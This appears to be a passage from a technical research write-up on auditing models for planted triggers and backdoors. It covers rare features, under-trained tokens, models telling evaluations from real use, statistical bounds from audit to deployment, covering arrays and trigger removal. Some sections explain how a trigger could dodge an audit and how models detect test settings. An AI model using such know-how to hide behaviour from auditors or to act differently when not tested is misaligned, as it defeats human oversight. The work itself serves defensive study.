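The last row is for a feature that never fires in a scan of 16 million tokens. Such a feature might be impossible to activate, or it might fire once in 5.3 million tokens on average, in which case a scan of this size would miss it 5% of the time.

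These numbers are for evenly spread activations, but a feature for a particular chess opening will fire many times in one document and not at all in thousands of others. With messages of 1,000 tokens, about 2,400 messages are enough to see the feature with 1.25 activations per million tokens if its activations are isolated, but it takes about 48,000 if they come in bursts of 20 per message.

Seeing a feature once covers only the degree-1 case. Two independent features at that frequency are both active on about 1.6 tokens in a trillion, so an auditor would need about 1.9 trillion tokens to see them together, and more if the features tend to exclude each other. A reported frequency is only an upper limit on δ. In the text-to-speech dictionary, if exactly 32 features are active at each token, δ is zero, as it was for the ballots with exactly 10 marks. The theorem that covered the ballots doesn't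 apply here, because the long tail shows that some arrangements are more likely than others.

Features are probably rarer than published frequencies indicate. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, the average update from a given error is proportional to ρ. An autoencoder trained in the usual way therefore learns rare features slowly and may not learn them at all. Larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts, so the frequency of the rarest feature found depends partly on dictionary size.

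Analysts then discard more of the rare features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a simple classifier gave nonzero weight to about 1,400 of 32,768 features, but only 116 of these met a further requirement that they be active at least 5% of the time. This filter is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it is a problem for an audit. Any feature that passes would turn up within about 60 tests, so a trigger is most likely to depend on the features that the filter removes.

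### Tokens that training never used

Some features may never have been on, even in training. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and may build it from different text. A username repeated thousands of times in the text used to build the vocabulary can get its own token but be missing from the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is an early study of how to detect such under-trained tokens automatically. Its title refers to SolidGoldMagikarp, a token that Rumbelow and Watkins publicized in a 2023 blog post.

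An auditor can search a model's weights for tokens that never appeared in training. The learned table of token vectors has one row per token, and the model uses a row only when its token is in the input. If the token never occurs in training, the row's gradient is always zero. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies a row by 0.99997, an unused row shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps, while gradient updates keep rebuilding the rows of common tokens. Without weight decay, the unused row keeps its random starting value. In both cases, the auditor may be able to identify the row by its length.

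The output side leaves a different trace. To predict the next token, the model compares its internal vector h with an output vector uₜ for each token t, and turns the results into probabilities pₜ. For step size s, gradient descent on the usual prediction loss changes uₜ by

−s·(pₜ − yₜ)·h,

where yₜ is 1 if t really is the next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, yₜ is always 0, so every step pushes uₜ a little way against h. All the unused tokens get similar pushes as long as their probabilities are similar, and their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Vocabularies often contain spare entries that are known to be unused. The auditor can average the vectors of these entries, list the other tokens whose vectors are closest to the average, and then try each candidate in a prompt. This also works for models that use one table for both input and output, where the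 length of a row is less informative. Bochkov's models with fixed binary codes have no trained input rows to inspect, so there the output side is the only place to look.

Scanning 65,536 rows takes very little computation, but an auditor waiting for a token that occurs once in ten billion would have to read about 30 billion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it.

But the scan finds a different kind of problem from a planted trigger. A model may respond strangely to an unused token, but nobody trained it to. Training a model to respond to a trigger also updates the trigger token's row, so the token may no longer look unused. It might be more useful to list tokens that never occur in the audit inputs but whose rows show clear signs of training, although most would be harmless. If the trigger is a rare combination of common tokens, all the rows involved look normal.

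### Telling tests from real use

The features discussed so far are frozen because they are rare. A feature could also be frozen because test inputs differ in some way from what users send. Several studies measure whether models can tell the two apart. A model that can do so has access to a feature on which a hidden behaviour could depend. This does not show that such a behaviour exists, since the model might identify every test correctly and still act the same way everywhere.

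*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In every family of closed models, newer releases scored higher than older ones.

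Whether a feature with an AUROC of 0.89 counts as frozen depends on how a trigger would use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.89 then puts their centres about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If a deviation appears whenever the score is closer to the real-use average, it appears on about 19% of tests, and 14 tests are enough to see it with 95% confidence. If it appears only when the score points to real use so strongly that one test in 1,000 reaches that level, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for the same confidence, while the deviation affects about 9% of real inputs. If only one test in 100,000 reaches the cut-off, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests, and the deviation affects about 0.6% of real inputs. The actual curves may have quite different tails, and AUROC provides little information about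 them.

Models also rely on different signs. *EvalDetectBench* reports that on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, GPT-5.4 more often discounted explicit signs of testing and relied on the underlying task, while the Claude Opus models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. There may be no single "test" feature that an auditor could remove for all models.

Researchers look in models' internal activity for the ability to notice a test while taking it, which is different from judging a transcript on request. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, that could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to make that distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 200 prompts from real conversations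 and 200 from evaluations, and found the two groups linearly separable in every model it examined. The separation was visible in base models and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning on example responses.

Separability alone is weak evidence. A linear rule can split 400 points into any two groups if the points have at least 399 coordinates and are in general position, and a language model's activations usually have thousands of coordinates. A better test is whether the rule also works on new prompts. The 2025 study reports that its probes generalised well even from simple training data. A probe that generalises may still be detecting a difference in style or topic that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

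Models seldom mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored 3,000 samples from each of six models and found no sign of evaluation awareness in more than 93.9% of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model Beam mentioned being tested at similar rates in evaluations and in deployment traffic, except in a jailbreak evaluation, which tries to get a model to break its rules. Beam's developers caution that a model which doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. The comparison can therefore expose an unrealistic evaluation, but similar rates don't establish whether the feature varies in the audit.

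Making tests more realistic may not stop models from suspecting them. The UK's AI Security Institute collects transcripts of its staff's real use of Claude Code, a programming tool, so that it can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the environment. A realistic environment can remove the environment's effect, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the task's effect may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the files and tools are.

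## Carrying an audit result over to deployment inputs

The formula for missed detections also limits how common a deviation can be. If m tests find no deviation, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it appears on at most about 3/m of inputs drawn in the same way. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that such a bound assumes independent trials from the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. Few audits use inputs drawn from that distribution.

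If nothing connects the audit distribution P to the deployment distribution Q, a clean audit puts no limit on the rate of harmful outputs in deployment. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harmful outputs may occur in a region that test inputs almost never reach but deployment inputs almost always do.

### A bound on the density ratio

The simplest connection is a number B such that no event is more than B times as likely under Q as under P. The appearance of the deviation is itself an event, so its deployment rate is at most B times its audit rate. With 95% confidence, m clean tests therefore bound the deployment rate by about

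3B/m.

For m = 10⁶ and B = 10⁴, the bound on the deployment rate is 3%, although the same tests bound the audit rate by 0.0003%. The deployment bound does not depend on the degree of the deviation, so it covers every possible trigger.

A small audit can't give a useful bound when B is large. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a clean run bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. If some kind of request is more than 174 times as common in deployment as in AdvBench, the bound for deployment exceeds 100%. Prompts written from shared templates weaken the bound further because they are not independent. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a rough correction that Kaur describes reduces the effective sample size from 520 to about 153. The bound for deployment then reaches 100% at a B of about 50.

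B is hard to find from data. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the distributions differ, but B depends on the single worst event, which an average similarity doesn't measure. The queries also represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

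An auditor who can draw inputs from Q can choose B. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests drawing a share 1/B of the test inputs from the deployment distribution and the rest from any other source. If the share is one tenth, every event is at least a tenth as likely in the audit as in deployment, so a million clean tests bound the deployment rate by 0.003%. The 100,000 deployment inputs would give the same bound on their own, but mixing lets the auditor use the other 900,000 tests for unusual or risky inputs without losing the guarantee.

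Li and colleagues use the mixture to bound the probability of a kind of failure no test has yet shown. Their procedure weights each newly found failure by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in the test. The developer therefore has to know that ratio for the inputs tested, as well as a limit on it. Beta testing often doesn't meet this requirement, because testers may use the system differently from the public in ways nobody has measured.

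A few new kinds of input need not ruin the bound. Suppose the ratio exceeds B only on a set of inputs that makes up a share u of deployment. Even if the model deviates on all of them, the deployment rate is at most

3B/m + u.

If messages about a new product will make up 2% of next year's traffic and none of the audit, they add two percentage points to the bound. But if some cue distinguishes every test from real use, u = 1 and the audit guarantees nothing about deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives this as a reason why it is hard to rule out deceptive systems by testing alone, since they might detect features found only in the test environment.

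### Many small shifts

Small changes in many features can also make B very large. Suppose 100 independent features are each on half the time in the audit and 60% of the time in deployment. The input with every feature on is (0.6/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times as likely in deployment. A million clean tests would then give an upper bound of about 250, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

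The largest ratio occurs on inputs that almost never appear, so using an average can give a tighter bound. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that Hölder's inequality allows bounds that use averages of the ratio instead of its maximum. In the simplest case, the deployment rate is at most the square root of the product of R and the audit rate, where R is the average of (Q(x)/P(x))² over audit inputs. Each shifted feature multiplies R by ½(1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.04, so R is about 50, and the million tests bound the deployment rate by 1.2%.

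If the model and the reference each have two possible outputs, low degree improves this further. At degree 2, each depends on at most four features by the Nisan–Szegedy bound, so the deviation depends on at most eight. Only the ratio for those eight matters. It is at most 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, so the deployment rate is at most about 0.0013%. The auditor doesn't need to know which eight features they are.

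### How large a low-degree deviation can be at one input

A model that outputs a real-valued score can depend on all its features even at degree 1, so counting features doesn't help carry an audit result over to deployment. But if a deviation is small on average in the audit, low degree still limits how large it can be at a single input.

Let φ(x) be the list of all terms of degree at most d, evaluated at x, and let a be the list of the deviation's coefficients, so that

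g(x) = aᵀφ(x).

Let M be the moment matrix, which has one row and one column per term. Each entry is the average, under P, of the product of the row's term and the column's term. Multiplying out the square of g and averaging gives

average of g² under P = aᵀMa.

The auditor wants the largest possible value of g(x)² when this average is 1. Suppose M is invertible. It then has a symmetric square root M^½, and

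g(x) = (M^½a)ᵀ(M^−½φ(x)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of such a product is at most the product of the two squared lengths, which here are aᵀMa and φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x). Therefore

g(x)² ≤ K(x) · (average of g² under P), where K(x) = φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x).

Setting a = M⁻¹φ(x) gives equality, so no smaller factor works for all deviations of degree d. The reciprocal 1/K(x), called the Christoffel function, is the smallest mean square under P of any polynomial of degree at most d that equals 1 at x. Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*, give this formula and use K to find outliers in data. *Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that this method works because, if x lies away from the data, a polynomial can be almost zero on all the data and still equal 1 at x.

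Take a single feature valued 0 or 1 that is on with probability q. The terms are 1 and x, and

M = [1, q; q, q],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its inverse is [q, −q; −q, 1] divided by q(1 − q). At x = 1 both terms equal 1, so K(1) is the sum of the inverse's four entries, (1 − q)/(q(1 − q)) = 1/q. The worst deviation is g(x) = x, which equals 1 when the feature is on and has a mean square of q. For a feature that is on once in a million inputs, the squared deviation at x = 1 can be a million times the audit average.

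For uniform inputs with features valued −1 and 1, the average product of two different terms is 0, and the average square of each term is 1. M is then the identity matrix, and K(x) is the sum of the squares of the terms, which is just the number of terms. With n = 100 and d = 2, this is 5,051 at every input. The worst deviation at the input with all features equal to 1 is

g(y) = (1 + s + (s² − 100)/2) / 5,051, where s = y₁ + … + y₁₀₀.

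The deviation equals 1 when every feature is 1, but its typical size on random inputs is about 0.014. It is never exactly zero, so an auditor could miss it only by treating small differences as noise.

For example, suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a million audit tests show no difference larger than 0.01. The mean squared difference is then at most about 0.01² + 3/10⁶, or 0.000103. Multiplying by 5,051 gives a bound of 0.52 on the squared difference at any single input, so the score at some input could still be off by as much as 0.72.

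Lasserre and Pauwels show that the average of K over the audit distribution equals the number of terms, whatever the distribution. So if K is small on common inputs, it must be large on some rarer ones. They also show that K doesn't depend on how one writes the polynomials, so coding a feature as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1 doesn't change K. But an encoding can change K if it changes which functions have degree at most d.

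K also gives a guarantee for models with two outputs. If both outputs are −1 or 1, every nonzero value of g² is 4, so if g(x) isn't zero at some x, the inequality becomes

audit rate ≥ 1/K(x).

If a million tests find no deviation, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a deviation at any input x where K(x) is below about 333,000. For a single feature, this covers a feature that is on in one of every 100,000 inputs, but not one that is on in one of every million.

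On uniform inputs, this guarantee is much weaker than the 2^-d bound. At n = 100 and d = 2, it requires about 15,000 tests instead of 12, because the worst polynomial for K takes many small values that a difference between two yes-or-no functions cannot take. But K does not require features to stay uncertain once the others are known, so it can be finite even under the ballot rule that exactly 10 of 100 boxes have marks.

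### From single inputs to the whole deployment distribution

Averaging K over Q bounds the mean squared deviation in deployment, but the bound is pessimistic because no single deviation is the worst for every input. The exact worst-case factor for the mean square is the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹M_Q, where M_Q is the moment matrix under Q.

In the example with 100 features that shift from 50% to 60%, K(x) is 101 at every input for deviations of degree 1. The largest eigenvalue is only about 5.8, compared with a density ratio of 83 million. If the auditor allows polynomials of every degree up to n, the eigenvalue equals the density ratio, because the worst deviation can then be nonzero only at the input with the largest ratio.

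Low degree also reduces what the auditor must know about deployment. The square of a degree-d deviation contains no term of more than 2d features, so its mean is the same under P and Q if they agree on the averages of all products of up to 2d features. For degree 1, the auditor needs to compare only single features and pairs, even if larger combinations have different frequencies.

### When the moment matrix has no inverse

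A singular M means that some nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has a mean square of zero under P. This polynomial is zero on every audit input, so it belongs to the vanishing ideal described earlier. Lasserre and Pauwels state the same condition in terms of data points, saying that M is singular if all the points lie where some nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero.

For a single 0/1 feature that is off throughout the audit, M = [1, 0; 0, 0]. The audit limits the deviation at x = 0, with a factor of 1, but sets no limit at x = 1, because for any c, g(x) = cx is zero throughout the audit and equals c at x = 1. In general, the audit limits the deviation at an input if every polynomial of degree at most d that is zero on all the audit inputs is also zero at that input. For such an input, the auditor can replace M⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions in which M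 is zero.

A singular matrix is harmless if the equations that make it singular also hold on every deployment input. In a one-hot encoding, for example, the features for each position add up to 1 on every audit input and every deployment input, because they all use the same encoding. The auditor has to find out whether deployment inputs violate any equation that holds on all audit inputs.

When M is estimated from samples, the estimate is always singular if there are fewer distinct samples than terms, and a rare feature that is absent from the samples looks frozen. *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in data analysis* (2017) relates the estimated Christoffel function to the true one in the limit of large samples, but an auditor with a fixed number of samples needs to know the error at that sample size.

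The matrix also grows quickly with n and d. At n = 100 and d = 2 it has about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. At n = 1,000 and d = 3 it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶, and storing them at eight bytes each would take over 200 petabytes.

*Scalable anomaly detection via a univariate Christoffel function* (2026) avoids the large matrix by using only the squared distance from x to each data point. For binary features, this distance is a degree-1 function of the data point, so the distance-based calculation covers only some of the possible deviations and can understate K(x). On 100 uniform features with d = 1, both methods give 101. If the audit holds one feature fixed at the opposite of its value in x, K(x) becomes infinite, but the distance-based value rises only to about 104. A high distance-based value is therefore still a reason for concern, but a low one doesn't show that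 the input is safe.

K can also serve as a filter after release. Lasserre and Pauwels used it to look for attacks in five sets of network connections, with three numbers describing each connection. On four of the five, it did about as well as methods designed for the task. A developer could send inputs with a large K(x) to a human reviewer. This would flag inputs about which the audit gives little information, whether or not the model deviates on them.

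### Continuous inputs

With real-valued inputs, an audit can limit deviations even where P has no probability. Suppose a model has one input between 0 and 1, which the audit draws uniformly from the lower half of the interval and deployment draws uniformly from the whole interval. The density ratio is infinite in the upper half, but a degree-1 deviation is a straight line, so if it is close to zero over the lower half, it can't be very far from zero over the rest. The mean squared deviation in deployment is at most about 7.5 times the audit's.

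The protection weakens as the degree rises. The table gives K at three inputs.

| Input | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (middle of the audited half) | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 (edge of the audited half) | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 (far end of the untested half) | 28 | 873 | 28,656 |

*Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection* (2026) describes this pattern as general: K grows at least exponentially with the degree outside the region the data cover, and at most polynomially inside it.

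Kalavasis and colleagues prove a version for many inputs. It requires Q to be log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Bell curves and uniform distributions on convex regions qualify, but a distribution with two separate peaks doesn't. Suppose also that no event is more than A times as likely under P as under Q. Then every deviation of degree d satisfies

average of g² under Q ≤ C_d · A^(2d) · (average of g² under P),

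where C_d depends only on the degree. The ratio A is the inverse of the one in the first bound. The audit may leave out whole regions of deployment, provided that it doesn't concentrate too heavily on a small part of what remains.

The proof uses an inequality by Carbery and Wright, which limits how often a polynomial can be close to zero under a log-concave distribution. If the average of |g| under Q is E, then |g| ≤ γ with probability at most

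C·d·(γ/E)^(1/d),

where C is a constant. Under P this probability is at most A times as large. Choosing γ = E/(2CdA)^d brings it down to ½, so |g| exceeds γ on at least half of audit inputs. The audit average of |g| is therefore at least γ/2, which bounds E. Applying the same argument to g², a polynomial of degree 2d, gives the theorem.

A more general version of the theorem applies to distributions that aren't log-concave, including audit and deployment inputs that never overlap. It uses a third, log-concave distribution that covers both. For example, if audit inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs are uniform between 2 and 3, the uniform distribution from 0 to 3 works. Each input distribution has three times the density of the covering distribution on its own interval, so the factor is C_d · 3 · 3^(2d), or 243·C₂ at degree 2. The theorem gives no value for C_d, so the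 auditor knows that a limit exists but not how large it is.

The result applies to polynomials, and neural networks can behave very differently. Kalavasis and colleagues fitted a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer ReLU network to a product of two sine waves, using data from a small rectangle. Both matched the target inside the rectangle, but only the polynomial kept following it for some distance outside.

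More recently, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) show in *Into the danger zone* that a suitable family of neural networks can learn certain target functions accurately on a box larger than the one the training data came from, however the test inputs are distributed within the larger box. The guarantee applies to extremely smooth functions whose later input variables matter less and less.

The required smoothness grows quickly with the size of the box. In one case that Adcock and colleagues' condition covers, the error falls almost in proportion to the number of training examples. In that case, the function may use at most one seventh of a fixed smoothness allowance if each side of the box is 25% longer than in training, and only about one fifty-first if each side is twice as long. Their theorem also assumes that the model is the best fit in its family to data from the target, which an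 attacker who plants a trigger has no reason to ensure.

Language models turn tokens into real-valued vectors, but that doesn't make either result apply to text. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues requires a distribution with a continuous density, which a distribution over a finite set of token vectors doesn't have. A polynomial can be zero at many of these vectors without being close to zero between them.

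### Binary inputs and low influence

The proof for continuous inputs doesn't apply to binary features, because Carbery and Wright's inequality doesn't hold for them. The inequality fails for the earlier example, the deviation x₁ + 1, which is zero on half of the inputs, and the audit set could be exactly that half.

Kalavasis and colleagues recover a transfer theorem by requiring that no feature has much influence on the deviation. For a real-valued function on uniform inputs, the influence of a feature is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. They rescale the deviation to have variance 1 and call the largest influence τ. For example, τ is 1 for a deviation that depends on only one feature and 0.01 for an equally weighted sum of 100 features.

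Low influence helps because of the *invariance principle* of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz. If no feature has much influence on a low-degree polynomial, its values have almost the same distribution whether each feature is drawn from a coin toss or a bell curve. For example, the sum of 100 coin tosses is distributed much like a bell curve, but a single toss is not. Carbery and Wright's inequality then applies approximately, with an error of order d·τ^(1/(8d)).

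In the binary theorem, deployment inputs are uniform, and the audit draws uniformly from a subset that contains a share σ of them. The theorem requires

σ ≥ c·d·τ^(1/(8d)),

where c is an unspecified constant. If σ were smaller than the error in the approximation, the whole audit set might fit inside the region where the deviation is close to zero. When the condition holds, the mean squared deviation in deployment exceeds the audit's by at most a factor of σ^(−2d), multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the degree.

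The condition is very strict. The constant c must be larger than ½, because otherwise the theorem would cover x₁ + 1 with x₁ frozen, a case where the theorem is false. Even at c = ½, an audit with one frozen feature (σ = ½) requires τ ≤ 1/65,536 at degree 2. After rescaling, the features' influences sum to at least 1, so the deviation must depend on at least 65,536 features. At degree 3, the minimum is about 282 billion features.

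Models with two outputs can't come close to meeting this limit. As before, if the model and the reference have degree at most 2, their difference depends on at most eight features, and at least one of these has an influence of ⅛ or more, which is over 8,000 times the limit at degree 2. The theorem is therefore relevant only to scores that are sums of tiny contributions from a huge number of features.

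As a premise for an audit, low influence also assumes away the triggers that the auditor is looking for. A trigger on one feature has the largest possible influence. The same problem affects an AND of k features, where each feature has an influence of

½ / (1 − 2^-k)

after rescaling, which is always more than ½. Adding conditions makes the trigger rarer but doesn't bring its influence below that level.

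An auditor who skips the rescaling could easily miss this. The theorem compares a feature's effect with the deviation's own variance, and both can be tiny. For example, flipping one feature of a random input changes a ten-feature AND on only one in 512 inputs, which looks like a small influence unless it is compared with that variance. As with Fourier weight, measurements of the whole model don't show how the feature's influence on the deviation compares with the deviation's variance. If a feature is frozen during the audit, the data contain no measurement of its influence.

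Training can make the condition fail even if nobody planted a trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when one feature is frozen during training in the diagonal linear networks described earlier, the condition holds early on and fails after a certain point. Suppose the target is the sum of 100 features, so that at first each contributes equally to the error and τ = 0.01. Once training has reduced the error in the coefficients of the other 99 features to 0.01 each, the frozen feature accounts for about 99% of the remaining variance. As the model fits its data better, more of its remaining error depends on this feature, which the audit has not varied either.

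Evidence for low influence would have to come from outside the audit data, for example from a design that caps the effect of each feature. But such a cap gives a simpler guarantee that needs no assumption about degree. Suppose that flipping one feature can change the model's score by at most 0.001, and the same holds for the reference, so the deviation changes by at most 0.002 per flip. If five features are frozen in the audit, the deviation on a deployment input is at most 0.01 larger than on the same input with those five features set back to their audit values. Such a cap is plausible for a score that combines thousands of weak signals, but impossible for a rule such as "refuse if the message asks for the password", because a single feature has to change the correct answer completely.

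## Tests in which the auditor chooses the inputs

An auditor who writes the test inputs can set each feature by a fair coin toss instead of waiting for a rare or frozen feature to occur. The tests then follow the uniform distribution, whatever the frequencies in real use, so the 2^-d bound applies again. Finding the trigger on two one-in-a-million words takes 12 tests instead of about 3 trillion messages, and finding a degree-1 deviation on a frozen feature takes six. The bound still requires the deviation to have low degree over all these inputs, including combinations that no user would ever send.

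### Inputs with few features on

The auditor can also choose tests that leave nothing to chance. One option is the set of inputs that Abbe and colleagues use to pin down a polynomial of degree d. With features valued 0 or 1, these are the inputs with at most d ones, and the auditor can work out the coefficients directly from the model's outputs. For degree 2, the all-zero input gives the constant term. Turning on feature i alone and subtracting the constant gives the coefficient of xᵢ. The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is then

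f(i and j on) − f(only i on) − f(only j on) + f(none on).

With 1,000 features this takes 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 queries.

The method needs exact measurements. Let w be the number of features that are on, and consider the deviation

g = ε(2w² − 4w + 1).

The function g has degree 2 and equals ε or −ε on every input with at most two ones. If ε is one millionth, an auditor would probably mistake these differences for rounding errors, but the deviation is almost 2 when all 1,000 features are on. A single test that sets each feature by coin toss would expose the deviation, since about 500 features would be on and g would be about 0.5. So it makes sense to add some random tests to the 500,501 systematic ones.

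### Flipping one feature at a time

An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can still find out which features a model uses. If the model has degree d and outputs only −1 or 1, flipping any feature that matters changes the output on at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of uniform inputs. This is because the model can be written as f = xᵢ·q + s, where q and s don't contain xᵢ, so flipping xᵢ changes f exactly where q is nonzero. If xᵢ matters, q is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so by the distance bound that Amireddy and colleagues state, it is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(1−d) of inputs.

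This bound is on the influence of xᵢ. Transferring an audit result to deployment required low influence, but here low degree means that every relevant feature has high influence.

At degree 3, each relevant feature has an influence of at least ¼, and the Nisan–Szegedy bound limits the number of relevant features to 12. The auditor can draw 20 random inputs and, for each input, flip each of 1,000 features one at a time. This takes 20,020 queries and finds all the relevant features with at least 95% probability.

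A halving search needs far fewer queries. The auditor starts with two inputs that give different outputs and, in one of them, switches half of the differing features to their values in the other. The output for this new input must differ from the output for one of the original inputs, so the auditor keeps those two inputs and repeats the step. After at most ten steps, the remaining two inputs differ in a single feature, which must be relevant. The auditor then looks for more relevant features by holding the known ones fixed and redrawing the rest. If any relevant feature is still missing, each redraw changes the output with probability at least ⅛, so 42 attempts per round are enough. The whole search takes about 1,200 queries. Testing every combination of 12 features takes another 4,096, so about 5,300 queries determine the full behavior of a two-valued model of degree 3 with 95% confidence.

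Flip tests can expose a fault even when the auditor doesn't know the correct output for each input. If changing the applicant's username changes a loan decision, something is wrong. But the tests depend heavily on the limit on degree. In an AND of 20 features, each feature has an influence of only one in 524,288, so flipping it on 20 random inputs will almost certainly show nothing. If the output is a real-valued score, a flip may also change it by too little to notice.

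### Covering every small combination

Software testers use covering arrays to try every combination of a few settings without trying every combination of all of them. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any k features. Any AND of k features is therefore true in at least one test, even if an attacker sees the whole set before choosing the trigger.

For 1,000 features, there is a covering array of 158 tests that includes every setting of every three features. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three features and eight settings for each choice, or about 1.33 billion settings in total. A random test misses a particular setting with probability ⅞, so 158 random tests miss about 0.91 settings on average. Since this average is below 1, some set of 158 tests must miss none. An auditor can find such a set by drawing random sets and checking them by computer,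 or can draw 180 random tests, which cover every setting with at least 95% probability.

The same calculation gives the sizes below. For comparison, the middle column shows how many random tests give a 95% chance of hitting one AND that the attacker chose beforehand.

| Features in the AND | Random tests for one fixed AND | Tests that can cover every AND among 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 51 |
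| 3 | 24 | 158 |
| 5 | 96 | 1,046 |
| 10 | 3,070 | about 62,300 |
| 20 | 3.1 million | about 115 million |

A covering array's guarantee depends on how many features a deviation uses, which can differ from the deviation's degree. For example, two tests, one with all features off and one with all on, include both settings of every feature. The deviation x₁ − x₂ has degree 1 but uses two features, and it is zero on both tests.

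A test can also include the trigger without revealing it. If the trigger makes a model approve a loan, nothing looks wrong when the model would have approved that loan anyway. The deviation therefore depends on both the trigger's features and the features that determine the ordinary decision. The auditor needs to cover combinations of both sets of features, or test each setting of the possible trigger features several times while varying the other features.

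Software testers use small values of k because they expect accidental faults to depend on few settings at once. An attacker who knows that an audit covers every combination of three features can use a trigger that depends on four.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

The methods so far assume that the deviation is simple. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the correct answers are simple. The suspect model can contain a trigger of any degree, as long as the model is accurate enough on average. The method uses the suspect model to produce a clean one, without determining whether the suspect model had a trigger.

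The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the method draws a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and uses it again to add the results. Each of the three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so a run fails less than half the time, and repeating it with new values of u makes the most common answer very reliable. An error at the input (x, y) does little harm because the calls use other inputs.

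For models with two-valued features, Goldwasser and colleagues require the correct answers to be close to a Fourier-heavy function h. If the features are −1 or 1, Fourier-heavy means that every nonzero coefficient of h has absolute value at least τ. A function of degree d with outputs −1 and 1 meets this condition with τ = 2^(1−d). Both h and the suspect model must have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². The auditor can check the model's error on random labelled examples.

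1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to list its large terms. With high probability, the list includes every term whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in absolute value and none below τ/2.
2. The auditor discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples. The estimate for a term is the average of the label times the term's value.
3. The clean model is the sum of the listed terms with their new coefficients.

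The Goldreich–Levin algorithm avoids trying every term by grouping terms by which of the first few features they contain. It estimates each group's weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, by querying pairs of inputs that agree on all the later features. It drops the groups with little weight and splits the others by whether their terms contain the next feature. Since the total weight is at most 1, few groups survive each stage.

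An attacker can't affect the list, except with negligible probability, because every model that meets the accuracy condition leads to the same one. The model and h each have a root mean squared error of at most τ/6, so the root mean squared difference between them is at most τ/3. By Parseval's identity, no coefficient can differ by more than that. Every term in h therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other term has a coefficient of at most τ/3, which is below the cut-off. The new coefficients come from the labels.

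For example, the model described earlier should always output 1, but it outputs −1 only when 20 particular features are all on. Here h is the constant 1 and τ = 1. The trigger contributes coefficients of about two millionths, far below the cut-off of ½, so the clean model always outputs 1. This removes the trigger without the 3.1 million tests that would probably have found it.

The method also removes rare exceptions that the model should keep. In the earlier example, the model should refuse only one kind of request, described by 40 features, but the clean model will answer that request too. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the clean model is accurate on average and independent of the attacker, but not that it gives the right answer on every input.

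The accuracy condition becomes very strict as the degree rises. For two-valued outputs, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)². This limit is one in 2,304 at degree 3 and about one in 38 million at degree 10, so confirming that a model meets it at degree 10 takes over 100 million labelled examples. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable for the method, because an attacker who deletes an entire term with coefficient τ adds only about τ² to the mean squared error, and querying the model will not recover the term.

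### Why removal depends on the distribution

Two further assumptions are that the inputs are uniform and that the attacker didn't choose the labels, though the labels can contain noise. An attacker who could change the labels could shift the coefficients in the second step.

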